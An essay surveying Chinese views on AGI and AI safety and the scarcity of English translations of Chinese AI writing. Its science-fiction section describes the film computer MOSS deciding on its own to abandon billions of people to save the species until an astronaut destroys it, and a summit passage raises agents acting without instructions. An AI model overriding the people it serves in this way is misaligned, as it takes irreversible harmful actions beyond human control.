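Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is closer to Western researchers who fear that AI could cause human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that shares this fear, quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zeng told the UN Security Council that people have not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He signed the 2023 pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. In February 2026 a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed him about why safety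 should come first. China Daily published excerpts in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

Some foreigners suspect that such warnings are for show. Logogram thinks this is unlikely for Huang, Zhou and Zhang, because they made many of their remarks in speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted those speeches in English. But Logogram concedes that some Chinese experts may talk about safety mainly to join a global class of visionaries.

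### The embodied route to AGI

Many Chinese researchers think that language alone cannot produce general intelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab compared statements by company heads and state scientists in 2026. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes a common plan with several stages:

- Researchers build a multimodal model, which handles text, images and other kinds of input together.
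- They add a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. A reasoning chatbot searches through possible sentences, whereas a world model searches through possible states of the world.
- They put the result into a robot. This is embodied AI (具身智能), which learns and acts through a body.
- The robot's successes and failures go back into training, so the system improves with each attempt and the loop closes.

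Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, a Beijing company that now also uses the name Z.ai, describes the move to AI that acts in the world as building a brain and then giving it hands and feet. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gives the main argument for it, which is that existing data, however vast, contains only what people have already expressed, and a machine that acts in the world can collect more. Zhang Bo expects AI to interact first with people through language, then with virtual worlds and finally with physical ones.

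Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has tried to raise an AI as parents raise a child. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he describes Tongtong, an agent that started in a small room with toys on a table. Zhu's team then gave her more space to walk and dance, an apartment with a family and a younger brother, and a kindergarten. She now lives in an "AI Town", where one task involving a stray cat required her to go back and forth between different people. Because Tongtong is a "digital citizen", she cannot give researchers the raw physical experience that others consider essential. Zhu dismisses most company talk of AGI as a way to raise money and attract attention.

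American laboratories expect a different loop, in which AI recursively improves itself through code. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, expected this to start once AI was good enough at coding and research. OpenAI's Sam Altman aims for fully automated AI research in 2028. That loop can run inside a data centre as fast as the chips allow, while a robot has to wait for physical events, such as a cup falling.

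Qian attributes the difference to what each country has. If automated coding decides the race, the side with the most chips will probably win. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they have reason to prefer a theory in which factories, robots and wide deployment matter more, and in which progress is slow enough for China's chip industry to catch up. She applies the same reasoning to the Americans, who have plenty of chips and less manufacturing.

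The explanation accounts better for the investment than for the ideas. Zhang Bo pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, long before the present chip shortage. The shortage may well explain why Alibaba and other companies are now racing to build robot "brains", and manufacturing strength may well explain why local governments pay for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. Qian herself thinks that constraint, official pressure to deploy AI and real conviction developed together.

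She also shows that the contrast is weaker in practice than in speeches. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of its own work back into training and had found over 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax, which has a commercial reputation, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement. By June, the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) was covering Chinese developers' efforts to close the gap in self-improving AI. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories generally understand AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", a definition that includes much work that doesn't need a physical body.

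Huang disagrees with Zhang Bo about what a body adds to AI. BAAI adapted its multimodal model, Emu3, to control robots, and it did as well as specialised models on a test of long tasks. Huang takes this as evidence that movement is one more kind of data that the same method can learn from. Zhang thinks intelligence emerges only when an agent perceives, acts and learns from the result. A test of robot skills cannot settle the disagreement, because a model trained on recordings might move a robot's arm well without learning from its own mistakes.

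### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu brought several leading Chinese developers together in Beijing for a summit called AGI-Next. A WeChat commentator posted the transcript, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* contains about half of the discussion in English.

The speakers were less triumphant than foreign readers might expect. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that China's success with open-source models, which anyone can download, made people feel good while the gap with America might be widening. Comparing only open models makes China look stronger than it is, because the best American models are mostly closed.

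Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, thought the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years was quite high. He said Chinese teams quickly reproduce anything that someone else has proved possible. But he thought China still needed its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as well as businesses willing to pay for software and more researchers ready to bet on unproven ideas.

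Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20 per cent and called that very optimistic. He estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and that his own side used most of what it had to serve customers. He hoped the shortage would force invention, such as designing chips and models together. He gave the figure off the cuff, but it's probably sincere, because he had an obvious reason to give a higher one.

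Lin also raised the panel's most concrete safety worry, in an exchange that ChinaTalk cut but Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* includes. He expects future agents to act on what they notice around them without waiting for instructions, so he worries less about what models say than about what they do, such as throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared developing such agents to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that he also expected "AI training AI" to become a reality.

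Yao thought self-improvement had already begun, though gradually. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had written 95 per cent of the code for its own project. Tang wanted developers to measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment, because making models larger is the crudest way to improve them.

Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, gave the strongest argument for continuing to develop AGI, which he took from his company's chatbot, Kimi. The argument is that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, so fear must not stop progress. Zeng Yi would answer that people can lose that future by hurrying. Kimi is also an unreliable source on this question, since Moonshot trains and sells it.

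### Di Dongsheng on spreading AI and living with it

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks the race to build the most powerful model may be a distraction. In a September 2025 essay, he compares the American approach to a Daoist seeking immortality, because he says Americans expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment and become godlike. China's "AI plus" approach, by contrast, puts AI into mines, ports, hospitals and workshops, where it improves like an experienced craftsman. On a visit to a robotics company, he admired a café where two robotic arms could make a thousand drinks a day.

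Di suspects that AI will keep approaching the moment of enlightenment without reaching it. He expects the investment bubble to burst between 2026 and 2030, and advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency.

Meanwhile he wants China to win over the rest of the world. He proposes subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread cheap Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary, in the way that Mao's forces gained the countryside before they took the cities. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he thinks whoever gathers their data and earns money from them will improve fastest. His proposed exports include military systems.

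Some of the essay is weak. Di claims that Chinese people have an innate ethnic talent for mathematics, but his evidence is photographs of Olympiad winners and AI teams, which cannot separate talent from schooling. He also overstates the contrast between the countries. He treats DeepSeek as one of the few Chinese companies pursuing AGI, but four months later the heads of several other Chinese companies discussed how to reach AGI at a summit named after it.

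Di's picture of society is much darker than his strategy. Cars replaced coachmen but created far more work for drivers, whereas he expects AI to create few new jobs, because robots will even build and repair other robots. He predicts that people will divide into those who control AI and those whom it controls, and that the second group will be poor, sick and trapped in an illusion designed for them. He would judge whether a country is truly socialist by the gap between these two groups' living conditions.

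Di expects work to become a privilege, and most people to contribute by consuming or by giving each other "emotional value". Marx thought that abundance would allow distribution according to need, but Di predicts "distribution according to disruption" (按闹分配), a pun on the socialist formula "distribution according to labour" (按劳分配). He reasons that once the rulers no longer need most people's work, strikes will have no force, and the groups that most alarm the government will get the largest subsidies. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a government with powerful AI might find it cheaper to watch and suppress the troublemakers than to pay them.

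### Wang Peng on the wrong road

Wang Peng, a senior expert at Tencent Research Institute, thinks the whole world is pursuing AGI the wrong way. Qian published an English translation of his 2026 essay for the institute, *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*. He argues that developers chose large language models because of a persuasive story, not the science. OpenAI's leaders believed they had to be first or perish. Google DeepMind had been building small, specialised systems for Go and protein folding, but after GPT-3 any company that held back risked losing its investors and staff.

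Wang's best example is Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. In Wang's account, Hassabis doubts that large models are enough but builds them anyway, because Google's search business pays for the computing that his medical research needs. Wang quotes him as saying that the crucial abilities "may not be" on the present path. Wang then restates this "in plain language" as saying that the path does not lead to AGI, a much stronger claim than Hassabis made.

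Wang's next argument is about electricity. He writes that the computing used to train leading models doubles every three to four months while power supply grows linearly, so even China's vast new dam on the Yarlung Tsangpo river could not keep up. He argues that cheaper AI won't help, because people respond by using far more of it. But his calculation assumes that computing demand will keep doubling and that each unit of computing will keep needing about as much electricity. Even if power did run short, that would slow the present method but wouldn't show that it is heading in the wrong direction. Huang could accept all of Wang's figures and still believe that next-token prediction is the only general path.

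Wang also describes the people harmed by the AI race. Kenyan workers earned between $1.30 and $2.00 an hour to read violent and hateful text so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid it, while OpenAI paid their employer $12.50 for each hour. He takes much of this from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Qian warns in a note that Wang's claims about data centres' water use are less reliable, since the figures depend on the baseline and many newer centres use much less water.

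Wang rejects universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He argues that AI companies can move their profits abroad and that money cannot replace the purpose and daily rhythm people get from work. Altman's trial gave a thousand low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They felt better for a while and worked fewer hours, but their long-term earnings didn't improve significantly. Wang suspects that such payments would really serve to keep people from revolting. Di also expects governments to buy peace, but through bargaining in which the most troublesome groups get more, whereas Wang expects a flat payment that leaves everyone quiet and powerless.

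### The Industrial Party and *The Morning Star of Lingao*

Ma Qianzu, a commentator with two million subscribers on the video site Bilibili, considers the debate about AGI almost irrelevant. He became one of the best-known voices of the Industrial Party, a loose online network of engineers, science students and military enthusiasts who judge a country largely by what it can build. It is not a political party, and he rejects the label. Afra Wang interviewed him for *First, Dig the Latrines* in 2026 about the movement's favourite novel, which he helped to write.

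*The Morning Star of Lingao* grew out of a forum discussion around 2006 about how many people it would take to build an industrial society from nothing in the past. Most time-travel stories of the period sent one person back to change a few events. In the novel, 500 modern Chinese land on the island of Hainan in the seventeenth century with twenty-first-century knowledge. Ma, then a structural engineer, chose the county of Lingao for the landing. Another writer, Xiao Feng, had the final say over the story and kept it going.

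Ma's first contribution was to have the travellers dig latrines, because several hundred excited people on a remote coast would face disease before any political problem. He also thought that whoever volunteers for the dirty work gradually gains authority over the rest. The travellers go on to rule through a Senate, while the local population has no political rights.

Afra Wang suggested to Ma that this looks much like the system the writers were criticising. He replied that the travellers at least state the arrangement openly, and that people with the most advanced means of production should hold power. Di starts from a similar division between a capable few and everyone else, but sees the gap between them as a sign that socialism has failed. Ma thinks rule by the capable few can be progress if they are open about it and help the majority compete.

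He applies the same cold reasoning to AI, which he thinks can already replace 99 per cent of workers. In 2003 his design institute was using small Excel programs to replace routine calculations. By his estimate, over 60 per cent of the staff in most companies did work that the technology of 2005 could have automated. They kept their jobs because a person could take spoken instructions from a manager, and now AI can do that too. He thinks a rupture may be only two years away, and he is preparing for it by exercising so that he lives to see what happens.

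Ma gives no evidence for the 99 per cent, and his own story counts against the speed he predicts. If companies kept so many people for twenty years after technology could have replaced them, something else was protecting those jobs. Ma thinks it was only the cost of communication, but employers may also want someone to blame when things go wrong, and AI that understands speech doesn't change that.

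### Thinking machines in Chinese science fiction

Chinese writers were imagining intelligent machines before the late 1970s. The robots and "electronic brains" in these early stories were obedient servants that also taught people. The scholar Wu Yan described the stories at a November 2020 seminar, which the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* covers. Between 1978 and 1983, authors such as Xiao Jianheng and Wei Yahua began to ask how such machines learn and what moral rules they should follow. Later stories were about machines that hide their intentions or rebel.

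Recent authors have followed the technology closely. Xia Jia, Hao Jingfang, Chen Qiufan and Mu Ming have all written about how a mind might arise from a neural network. Many of their stories are set in the near future and show some influence from the British television series *Black Mirror*.

The writer Fei Dao uses the film *The Wandering Earth* (2019) to explain what worries him. In the film, which takes its premise from a novella by Liu Cixin, the sun is about to destroy the Earth, and people have built enormous engines to push the planet to another star. As the Earth passes Jupiter, Jupiter's gravity captures it. MOSS, the computer that runs a space station guiding the journey, calculates that the Earth is lost. It decides to leave with the station's human embryos, seeds and archive of civilisation, and to abandon the billions of people below. An astronaut whose son is on the Earth sets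 fire to the computer and flies the station into a plume of burning gas, and the explosion pushes the Earth free.

MOSS is trying to preserve humanity and hates no one. Its plan would save the species but sacrifice almost everyone alive, and the audience is plainly meant to side with the astronaut. Whether MOSS is misaligned depends on whether its makers cared more about the species or about living people, and Zhou's 45-degree line cannot be used to settle that. Fei Dao thinks people are like parents to AI, because it learns its principles from the data they give it. He asked what would happen if they taught it the relationship in this film.

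His fellow novelist Baoshu was less sure that AI would resemble the people who made it. In 2020 he thought that systems which imitate human thinking were unlikely to become the powerful AI of fiction, and that a radically different design might do so, with a mind people could not understand. Huang, by contrast, thinks that prediction is the essence of all intelligence, in animals and people as well as machines.

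Xia Jia argues that today's dreams of powerful AI reflect a need for emotional labour, for someone to talk to and be understood by, whereas the robots in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", were factory workers without souls. Di expects people to survive by offering one another such comfort after machines have taken the other jobs, but if Xia Jia is right, many of their customers will prefer to get it from a machine.

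## The view that too little is translated

Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence reached English by chance, but most Chinese writing on advanced AI has not been translated. The simplest explanation for why the West reads so little of it is that hardly anyone translates it, because few people have the skill and few publishers or governments pay for the work.

### Reading in one direction

People who hold this view start with the difference in what Chinese and Western developers can read. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, host Michael Chui, a former AI practitioner, pointed out that many Chinese developers read and even co-write English papers, while very few Western ones keep up with material in Chinese, "even when a lot of it is published openly". His co-host, Anna Bernasek, compared this to a one-way mirror. This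 can happen without secrecy, because a Chinese engineer must read English to follow the field, whereas an American engineer can have a whole career without reading Chinese.

Ding's own history shows how few translators there are and how much can depend on chance. His family moved from Shanghai to Iowa City when he was three, and his parents made him go to Chinese school for three hours every weekend. Later, at Oxford, he interned at a new centre on AI governance that preferred applicants with some Chinese. There he came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by Tencent and CAICT, the ministry think tank. The book was public and its subject worried Western governments, but few Western analysts had looked at it. He translated chapters and e-mailed them to colleagues, and the e-mails grew into ChinAI.

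Bing Song similarly complains that few if any of the Chinese philosophers' discussions of AI's threats have reached Western-language media. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), an anonymous piece for ChinaTalk, describes the same pattern in policy debates. When Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio or the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an interview, several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse it, but English speakers seldom give Chinese debates the same attention.

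AI Frontiers counted, on average, about fifteen pieces of mainland coverage for each Western essay. After the American senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk from AI, a prominent Chinese commentary also focused on the Western side. It stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, although two of the speakers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, were leading Chinese academics.

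The Chinese writing that English readers miss can change their picture of the country. People in China argue about privacy, though many English readers imagine that they have none and do not argue about it. Ding has translated a survey of thousands of Chinese adults in which an overwhelming majority opposed the sharing of facial data. He has also translated Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University professor who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, in June 2023, Ding named an investigative report on how algorithms set food-delivery drivers' deadlines as one of the most important turning points in the Chinese debate, and said that foreigners almost never talk about it.

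The lack of translation is less of a problem for technical research. Chinese laboratories publish much of their machine-learning work in English, so an American who reads no Chinese can still learn how their models work. Western readers mainly miss the essays, commentary, journalism and philosophy in which people argue about what AI is for, because authors write these in Chinese for readers at home.

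### 256 books in 31 years

*The changing dynamics in the translations of Chinese humanities and social sciences* (2025), by Manuel Pavón-Belizón, a researcher at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, draws on 256 Chinese works that appeared in English translation between 1989 and 2019, or about eight a year. His earlier count, for his doctoral thesis *The Translation and Circulation of Contemporary Chinese Humanities and Social Sciences* (2022), was lower, at 195, at least partly because he stopped at 2018 and included only publishers in Europe and North America.

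The yearly figures in the thesis rise steeply. He found only 50 books from 1989 to 2009, fewer than two and a half a year, and 145 from 2010 to 2018, about sixteen a year. From 2015 to 2018 the average was almost 25 a year.

He divides the thirty years into three phases. In the early 1990s Western publishers wanted books about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the army's suppression of them. Eight of the fifteen translations from 1989 to 1991 were by or about people involved, such as the journalist Liu Binyan and the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi, both of whom ended up in the United States. Many other titles reflected modernisation theory, the view that China would sooner or later move towards a market economy and liberal democracy.

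After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, editors realised how little they knew about its thinkers. They commissioned anthologies, which could introduce a dozen authors at once, and then a growing number of books by single authors. In the 2010s Chinese institutions began to promote translations themselves, and helped pay for about two-fifths of the books published between 2010 and 2018.

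Even the later figures are small. The French sociologist Gisèle Sapiro told Books and Ideas (2015) that 25 years earlier Cambridge University Press alone had translated ten to fifteen books a year from French. That is at least four times as many as all the publishers in Pavón-Belizón's thesis together produced from Chinese in an average year before 2010. By 2015 Cambridge was translating only two or three French books a year. Sapiro found that cost was a far bigger obstacle to translation than politics in the cases she had studied.

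The 256 books are a poor measure of Chinese writing about AI because of Pavón-Belizón's selection criteria. *Chinese works in the humanities and social sciences translated and published* (Pavón-Belizón, 2025) counts only whole volumes by authors from the People's Republic who have worked on the mainland. It excludes journal articles, newsletters and WeChat essays, so Ding's translation of Zhao's essay is missing. It also excludes fiction, natural science, and authors in Taiwan and the diaspora. Pavón-Belizón left out English books from publishers inside China, which reach few foreign readers, and any title he could not confirm was a translation. Publishers often leave the translator's name off the cover, so he has probably missed some translations.

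These choices make the count too low as a measure of everything available in English. It could still be far too high for work on AI, since he recorded titles, publishers and funders but not subjects. Song's collection of philosophers' essays on AI came out in 2021, after the count ends. The count does show that, for most of the period, English-language presses were willing to take on very few book-length works of Chinese scholarship.

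Translation into Chinese has been going on for much longer and on a larger scale. Yan Fu, who translated European thinkers for Chinese readers around 1900, wrote in 1902 that a country in China's position should seek useful knowledge without asking whether it was Chinese or Western. In the 1980s China went through a "translation fever" for Western philosophy and social science. Chinese publishers have since brought out books on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark. No Chinese book on superintelligence has a comparable place in the English-language debate.

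### Why English takes in so little

Sociologists have a general explanation for this imbalance that has little to do with China. Heilbron (1999), in *Towards a sociology of translation*, describes book translation as a world system with English at its centre. Publishers everywhere translate a lot from the core languages and little from the peripheral ones.

Palumbo (2021), in *"Visible" at Last?*, explains that a language's international position depends on how many people speak it as a second language and how many of the world's translations come from it, rather than on its number of native speakers. English supplied about 40 per cent of all translated books in 1979 and around 60 per cent in 2007, while the number of books translated from it each year rose from about 20,000 to about 67,000. Chinese, with more than a billion native speakers, has supplied less than one per cent of the world's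 translations.

Publishers in a central language have less reason to look outside it. English-language publishers already have more English manuscripts than they can print, and a translation adds the costs of the translator, rights and promotion. Palumbo also reports that many American editors can't read foreign languages. If they are offered a Chinese book on superintelligence, they have to trust someone else's opinion of it, which is one reason personal recommendations matter so much.

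Publishers in other Western countries often translate Chinese books only after an English edition has appeared, and some work from the English text. A book without an English-language publisher may therefore never appear in Italian or Spanish either.

The common claim that only three per cent of books published in Britain and America are translations exaggerates how closed English is. Palumbo notes that researchers have questioned the reliability of such figures. By number of translations, English ranked fourth among the languages into which publishers translated between 1979 and 2007, behind German, French and Spanish. Palumbo's analysis of more recent American records suggests that interest in translated books is growing. But the English-language book market is so big that a few thousand translations can easily go unnoticed.

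Heilbron's model supports the view that too little is translated, because it predicts a shortage of Chinese writing in English even without hostile governments or censors. An Indonesian or Turkish philosopher of AI would face the same barrier. But only China and the United States have several companies near the front of AI research, so English readers lose more by missing Chinese debates.

### The American government's translators

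Governments can pay for translations that publishers won't, and the United States once did. From 1974 the public could buy translated foreign news reports from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), a branch of the CIA that monitored foreign media. Journalists and scholars came to rely on the service, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports*. In 1992 the deputy director of FBIS said that officials in the intelligence and policy agencies strongly supported public access, because outside scholars used the material to improve the national debate.

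The government turned FBIS into the Open Source Center in 2004, and on 31 December 2013 the CIA ended public access to its translations. The Center's staff went on translating, but only for the government. A CIA spokesman said that the public feed was out of date, that updating it would cost too much, and that people could now find foreign sources and machine translation online. In 2013, though, machine translation from Chinese was often barely readable. Subscribers were still angry three months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Missing the Open Source Center / World News Connection* (2014).

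The closure is weaker evidence of a shortage of translated AI writing than people who cite it may think. FBIS translated mostly news about politics and international affairs, and the public had already lost access when Huang Tiejun's article on the "superbrain" appeared in 2015 and Zhao's essay in 2018. The service had trained staff and a searchable database going back decades, so it might have started to cover such writing if it had stayed open, but its editors would have needed a reason to take an interest in philosophers.

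Members of Congress have tried twice to build a replacement. In 2021 two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a bill for an Open Translation and Analysis Center, which would have provided $80 million a year from 2022 to 2026. According to The Business Standard's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armory to respond to China*, a congressional aide said the aim was essentially to recreate FBIS, at least for China. The centre would have put speeches, journal articles, commentaries and procurement contracts on a free website, with notes to help non-experts understand the Party's phrases and judge an author's importance. The bill did not become law.

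Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat who had sponsored the first bill, tried again in April 2024 with the Republican Mike Gallagher and Senator Tammy Baldwin. In *Castro, Gallagher, Baldwin Introduce Open Translation Center Act* (Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro, 2024), Castro argues that America can't afford to have competitors who know more about it than it knows about them. This time the sponsors asked for $85 million in the first year and $80 million in each of the next four. The bill would have authorised this spending but not provided the money, so the centre would still have had to win its budget every year. The bill seems to have died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

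Eighty million dollars would pay 800 people $100,000 each, so the centre would have been much larger than the newsletters that now do much of this work. It is less clear whether it would have translated many essays on AI and civilisation. The US House of Representatives' *Open Translation Center Act of 2024* (2024) lists official documents, speeches, semi-official journals, state media, the papers of state-owned companies and "internet and social media posts" as examples of suitable texts. Writing by Zhao, who works at a state academy, could have qualified, but a cult novel about time travel would have been harder to justify.

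Copyright would also have limited what the centre could publish. The sponsors wanted it to respect foreign authors' rights and to offer the public only a summary where it could not publish a full translation. Copyright had already made the old service less valuable in its last years. A Chinese publisher may refuse permission or fail to answer even when there is money for translators.

### How the newsletters survive

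With books expensive and the government service closed, newsletters have taken on a large share of the translating. Their advantage is mostly cost. A book publisher has to recover the price of each translation from sales of that book, whereas newsletter subscribers pay for a whole year of issues, so an essay by an unknown philosopher can appear beside a popular piece about a chip company. Newsletters also have no printing costs, and a translator can send out a text within days of finding it.

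Ding usually publishes one full translation a week, or about 50 a year. That is twice the number of books that all the publishers in Pavón-Belizón's thesis together produced in an average year at the end of the 2010s. Ding's texts are much shorter than books, but an argument about superintelligence often fits into an article.

Funding for translation comes from several sources. Ding has a university salary, and some ChinAI readers pay for subscriptions. ChinaTalk reserves some articles for paying subscribers, including Bit Wise's piece on how seldom English speakers engage with Chinese thinkers, which contains a full translation of a panel discussion. Interpret: China, the CSIS archive, started with foundation grants, which eventually run out.

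Such arrangements are fragile. If a translator changes jobs, has a child or loses interest, a whole series of translations can stop, and nobody is paid to take over. Subscribers also influence what is published. ChinaTalk has grown while moving away from translation. Its growth has other causes too, such as wider coverage of chips and defence, but a writer who lives on subscriptions will notice if readers prefer explanations of China to translations of Chinese authors.

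### Texts that are already in English

Critics of this view can say that what is lacking is mostly readers. When the first translation bill came before Congress in 2021, The Business Standard noted that "an enormous volume" of translated Chinese material was already free online. There is more now, including work by some of the best-known writers on advanced AI, such as Zhao, who appears in the collection that Song edited. CSET has translated an interview with Zhu Song-Chun. Yuan (2025) reports in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that Zhu uses the interview to urge China to explore several routes to general intelligence at once and not simply follow America's large models. Logogram covers three scientists because Western media have paid them less attention.

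The available readership figures partly support the critics. Sinification, which translated Di's essay on AI strategy, has a tiny readership compared with the two million subscribers of the Industrial Party commentator Ma Qianzu. Subscriber numbers don't show how many people finish a particular essay, and many of Sinification's readers probably subscribe for its foreign-policy coverage. Probably no more than a few thousand English speakers have read any one of these texts on AI to the end.

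The rise in translated books also counts against the simplest version of the view, that a shortage of English texts is the whole problem. The number of books translated each year grew about tenfold between the period before 2010 and the late 2010s. If that were so, readers and editors should have engaged more with Chinese thinkers as the number grew, yet Bit Wise was still making the old complaint in 2024. This evidence is suggestive at best, because few of the new books may have been about AI. Chinese institutions also helped to pay for many of them, so the growth does not show that English readers wanted them.

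A more direct test would be to count the Chinese-language sources and translated Chinese works cited in major English books and reports on advanced AI, and to repeat the count every few years. If citations rose as translators published more, the shortage of translations would be a large part of the explanation. If they stayed flat, the people who write those reports would need to explain why, since many of them have research assistants who could search the archives.

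Defenders of the view reasonably reply that a text can be in English and still be hard to find or put in context. The translations are scattered over dozens of websites, some behind paywalls, and many give newcomers little indication of whether the author is a famous philosopher or a minor official. For this reason, the sponsors of the 2021 bill wanted a single website with explanatory notes. Readers also can't look for authors they have never heard of. Even Ding had not heard of Zhao, so a reader who follows only the English debate is unlikely to search for him.

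Wang Hui, a critic of Chinese modernisation who teaches at Tsinghua, is the most translated author in the thesis, with six books in English. Pavón-Belizón argues that translation alone did not make his name. Wang spent time at foreign universities and knew editors abroad, and writers in journals such as *New Left Review* were already arguing about capitalism and the state when he offered them a Chinese view. His translators and editors presented him as someone with an answer to their readers' questions, which Pavón-Belizón calls "interventional translation". Translation of this kind can partly make up for the weak position of a language.

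Ding did something similar when he titled his issue on Zhao *The Bostrom of China?*, because readers could tell from the comparison which debate the essay belonged to. Zhu's interview would be just as easy to connect with the English-language argument over whether larger models are enough for AGI, but somebody who knows both debates has to write the introduction, and such people are even rarer than translators. Translating more, especially books, would help, but a hundred new essays in an archive would probably do less for the debate than ten with a good editor.

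Some of the silence may also be because there is less to translate. In 2023 Ding, who reads far more of the Chinese material than most of his audience, judged that discussion of AGI and long-term safety was "not as robust and deep" in China as in Western countries. He also gave a counterexample. Zhou Zhihua, who leads a strong research group in AI at Nanjing University and is known to few English readers, had argued in a Chinese computing journal that researchers should not even touch strong AI.

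## The view that translators choose texts for security purposes

Even a small group of translators could give English readers a fair sample of Chinese thought, but some critics think they choose texts too narrowly. On this view, Western governments and foundations pay for translation to learn what a rival intends, so translators work on plans, speeches and strategy papers and leave essays about humanity's future untranslated.

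The US Naval War College fits this description. Its China Maritime Studies Institute translates Chinese journal and newspaper articles, and Erickson announces one from November 2025 in *Translations (Published)*, about preparing China's marines for "high-end maritime warfare". But a naval college has little reason to translate Zhao Tingyang, so the critics have a better case against general archives such as Interpret: China, whose editors at CSIS promise "a more objective understanding of China".

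### 335 texts from Interpret: China

Ping and Li (2026) examined that promise in *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*. They compared 335 Chinese texts from the archive, written between 1979 and 2025, with their English translations. They looked for patterns in the texts' genres, topics, authors and sources, and in the tags the editors attach to them. They also used concordances, which list every use of a word with the words around it, and interpreted the results in light of the history of the period.

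Ping and Li found that the archive most often presents China as a geopolitical rival or a growing economy, and that texts on Taiwan and military tension come in bursts. Three less dominant themes are China's diplomacy, its culture and history, and its regional and maritime affairs. Much of the language expresses grievance, urgency and a need to manage threats. The English translations often keep this tone because it is already in the Chinese. Ping and Li conclude that the editors shape the collection's meaning more by choosing texts and adding material around them than by altering the texts.

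Because they had the originals, their finding about wording is fairly secure for this archive. It is harder to say how slanted the selection is, since they studied only the texts the editors chose. Chinese policy journals publish a lot about the United States, so a random sample from them might look much the same. The editors also say on their front page that they want to fuel discussion of "strategic topics", so the prevalence of such topics is no surprise, though it does make "objective" a generous description.

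Translators elsewhere may influence readers more through wording than through their choice of texts. *中国国家形象在科技政策翻译中的再建构* ("Reconstruction of China's Image in Science Policy Translation"), a Chinese study, examines CSET's translation of a government plan for scientific literacy. It found the English accurate on the whole, but accused the translators of taking key terms out of context and so making China seem aggressive and remote from its people. It judged the English partly against official Chinese translations, whose translators have an obvious interest in a flattering picture. CSIS's *Translation Matters* traces some of the US State Department's 2020 conclusions about China's long-term aims partly to a faulty translation.

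Some Chinese critics accuse American translation projects of cherry-picking. *The Influence of U.S. Think Tanks on Taiwanese Identity-Formation*, a Tsinghua University student's essay in The Yale Politic, reports that Gao Yuxia and Ren Dongsheng (2024) see the projects as a revival of Cold War practice, with editors picking out the Party's most forceful rhetoric. The Cold War comparison is fair, since Interpret: China takes the American study of Soviet leaders as its model, according to Moriyasu (2023) in *U.S. translation project opens window on China's ambitions, fears*. Proving the cherry-picking would again require a sample of the texts the editors left out.

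The student also argues that American translations encourage people in Taiwan to see themselves as separate from China. People in Taiwan can read the Chinese originals, so any influence would have to come from the commentary. The student also claims that translated material played a part in Taiwan's Sunflower protests of 2014, even though the essay dates the translation projects to the late 2010s.

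### What the editors look for

In *Palladium*, Tanner Greer explained the Center for Strategic Translation's choice of texts by describing the sources foreign scholars had lost. In the 1990s and 2000s they could carry out field surveys in China and interview officials. By 2022 the archives had closed, officials had stopped giving interviews and field surveys had become impossible. Party documents were still available because the leadership cannot direct some 96 million members without telling them what it wants.

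The leadership gives much of this direction through slogans, which outsiders easily miss. Between 2002 and 2017, for example, four Party Congress reports called the first two decades of the century a period of "strategic opportunity". In October 2022 Xi Jinping said instead that opportunities, risks and challenges were "concurrent". Greer takes the change to mean that the Party no longer expects a peaceful world in which China can concentrate on growth. Readers who do not know the earlier phrases will miss such changes, so the Center adds an introductory essay and footnotes to every translation and links it to a glossary of slogans.

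This is a good argument for translating and annotating Party documents if the aim is to predict what China's government will do, but it does not apply to translating philosophers, who do not coordinate anyone's actions.

Greer described the selection process in an interview with City Journal. The staff start with a topic, such as what the Party has learned from the collapse of the Soviet Union, then read dozens of essays by Chinese academics and commission translations of five to eight that seem representative. Academics who hold no office can speak more plainly than officials, and if dozens of them raise the same themes, Greer infers a consensus.

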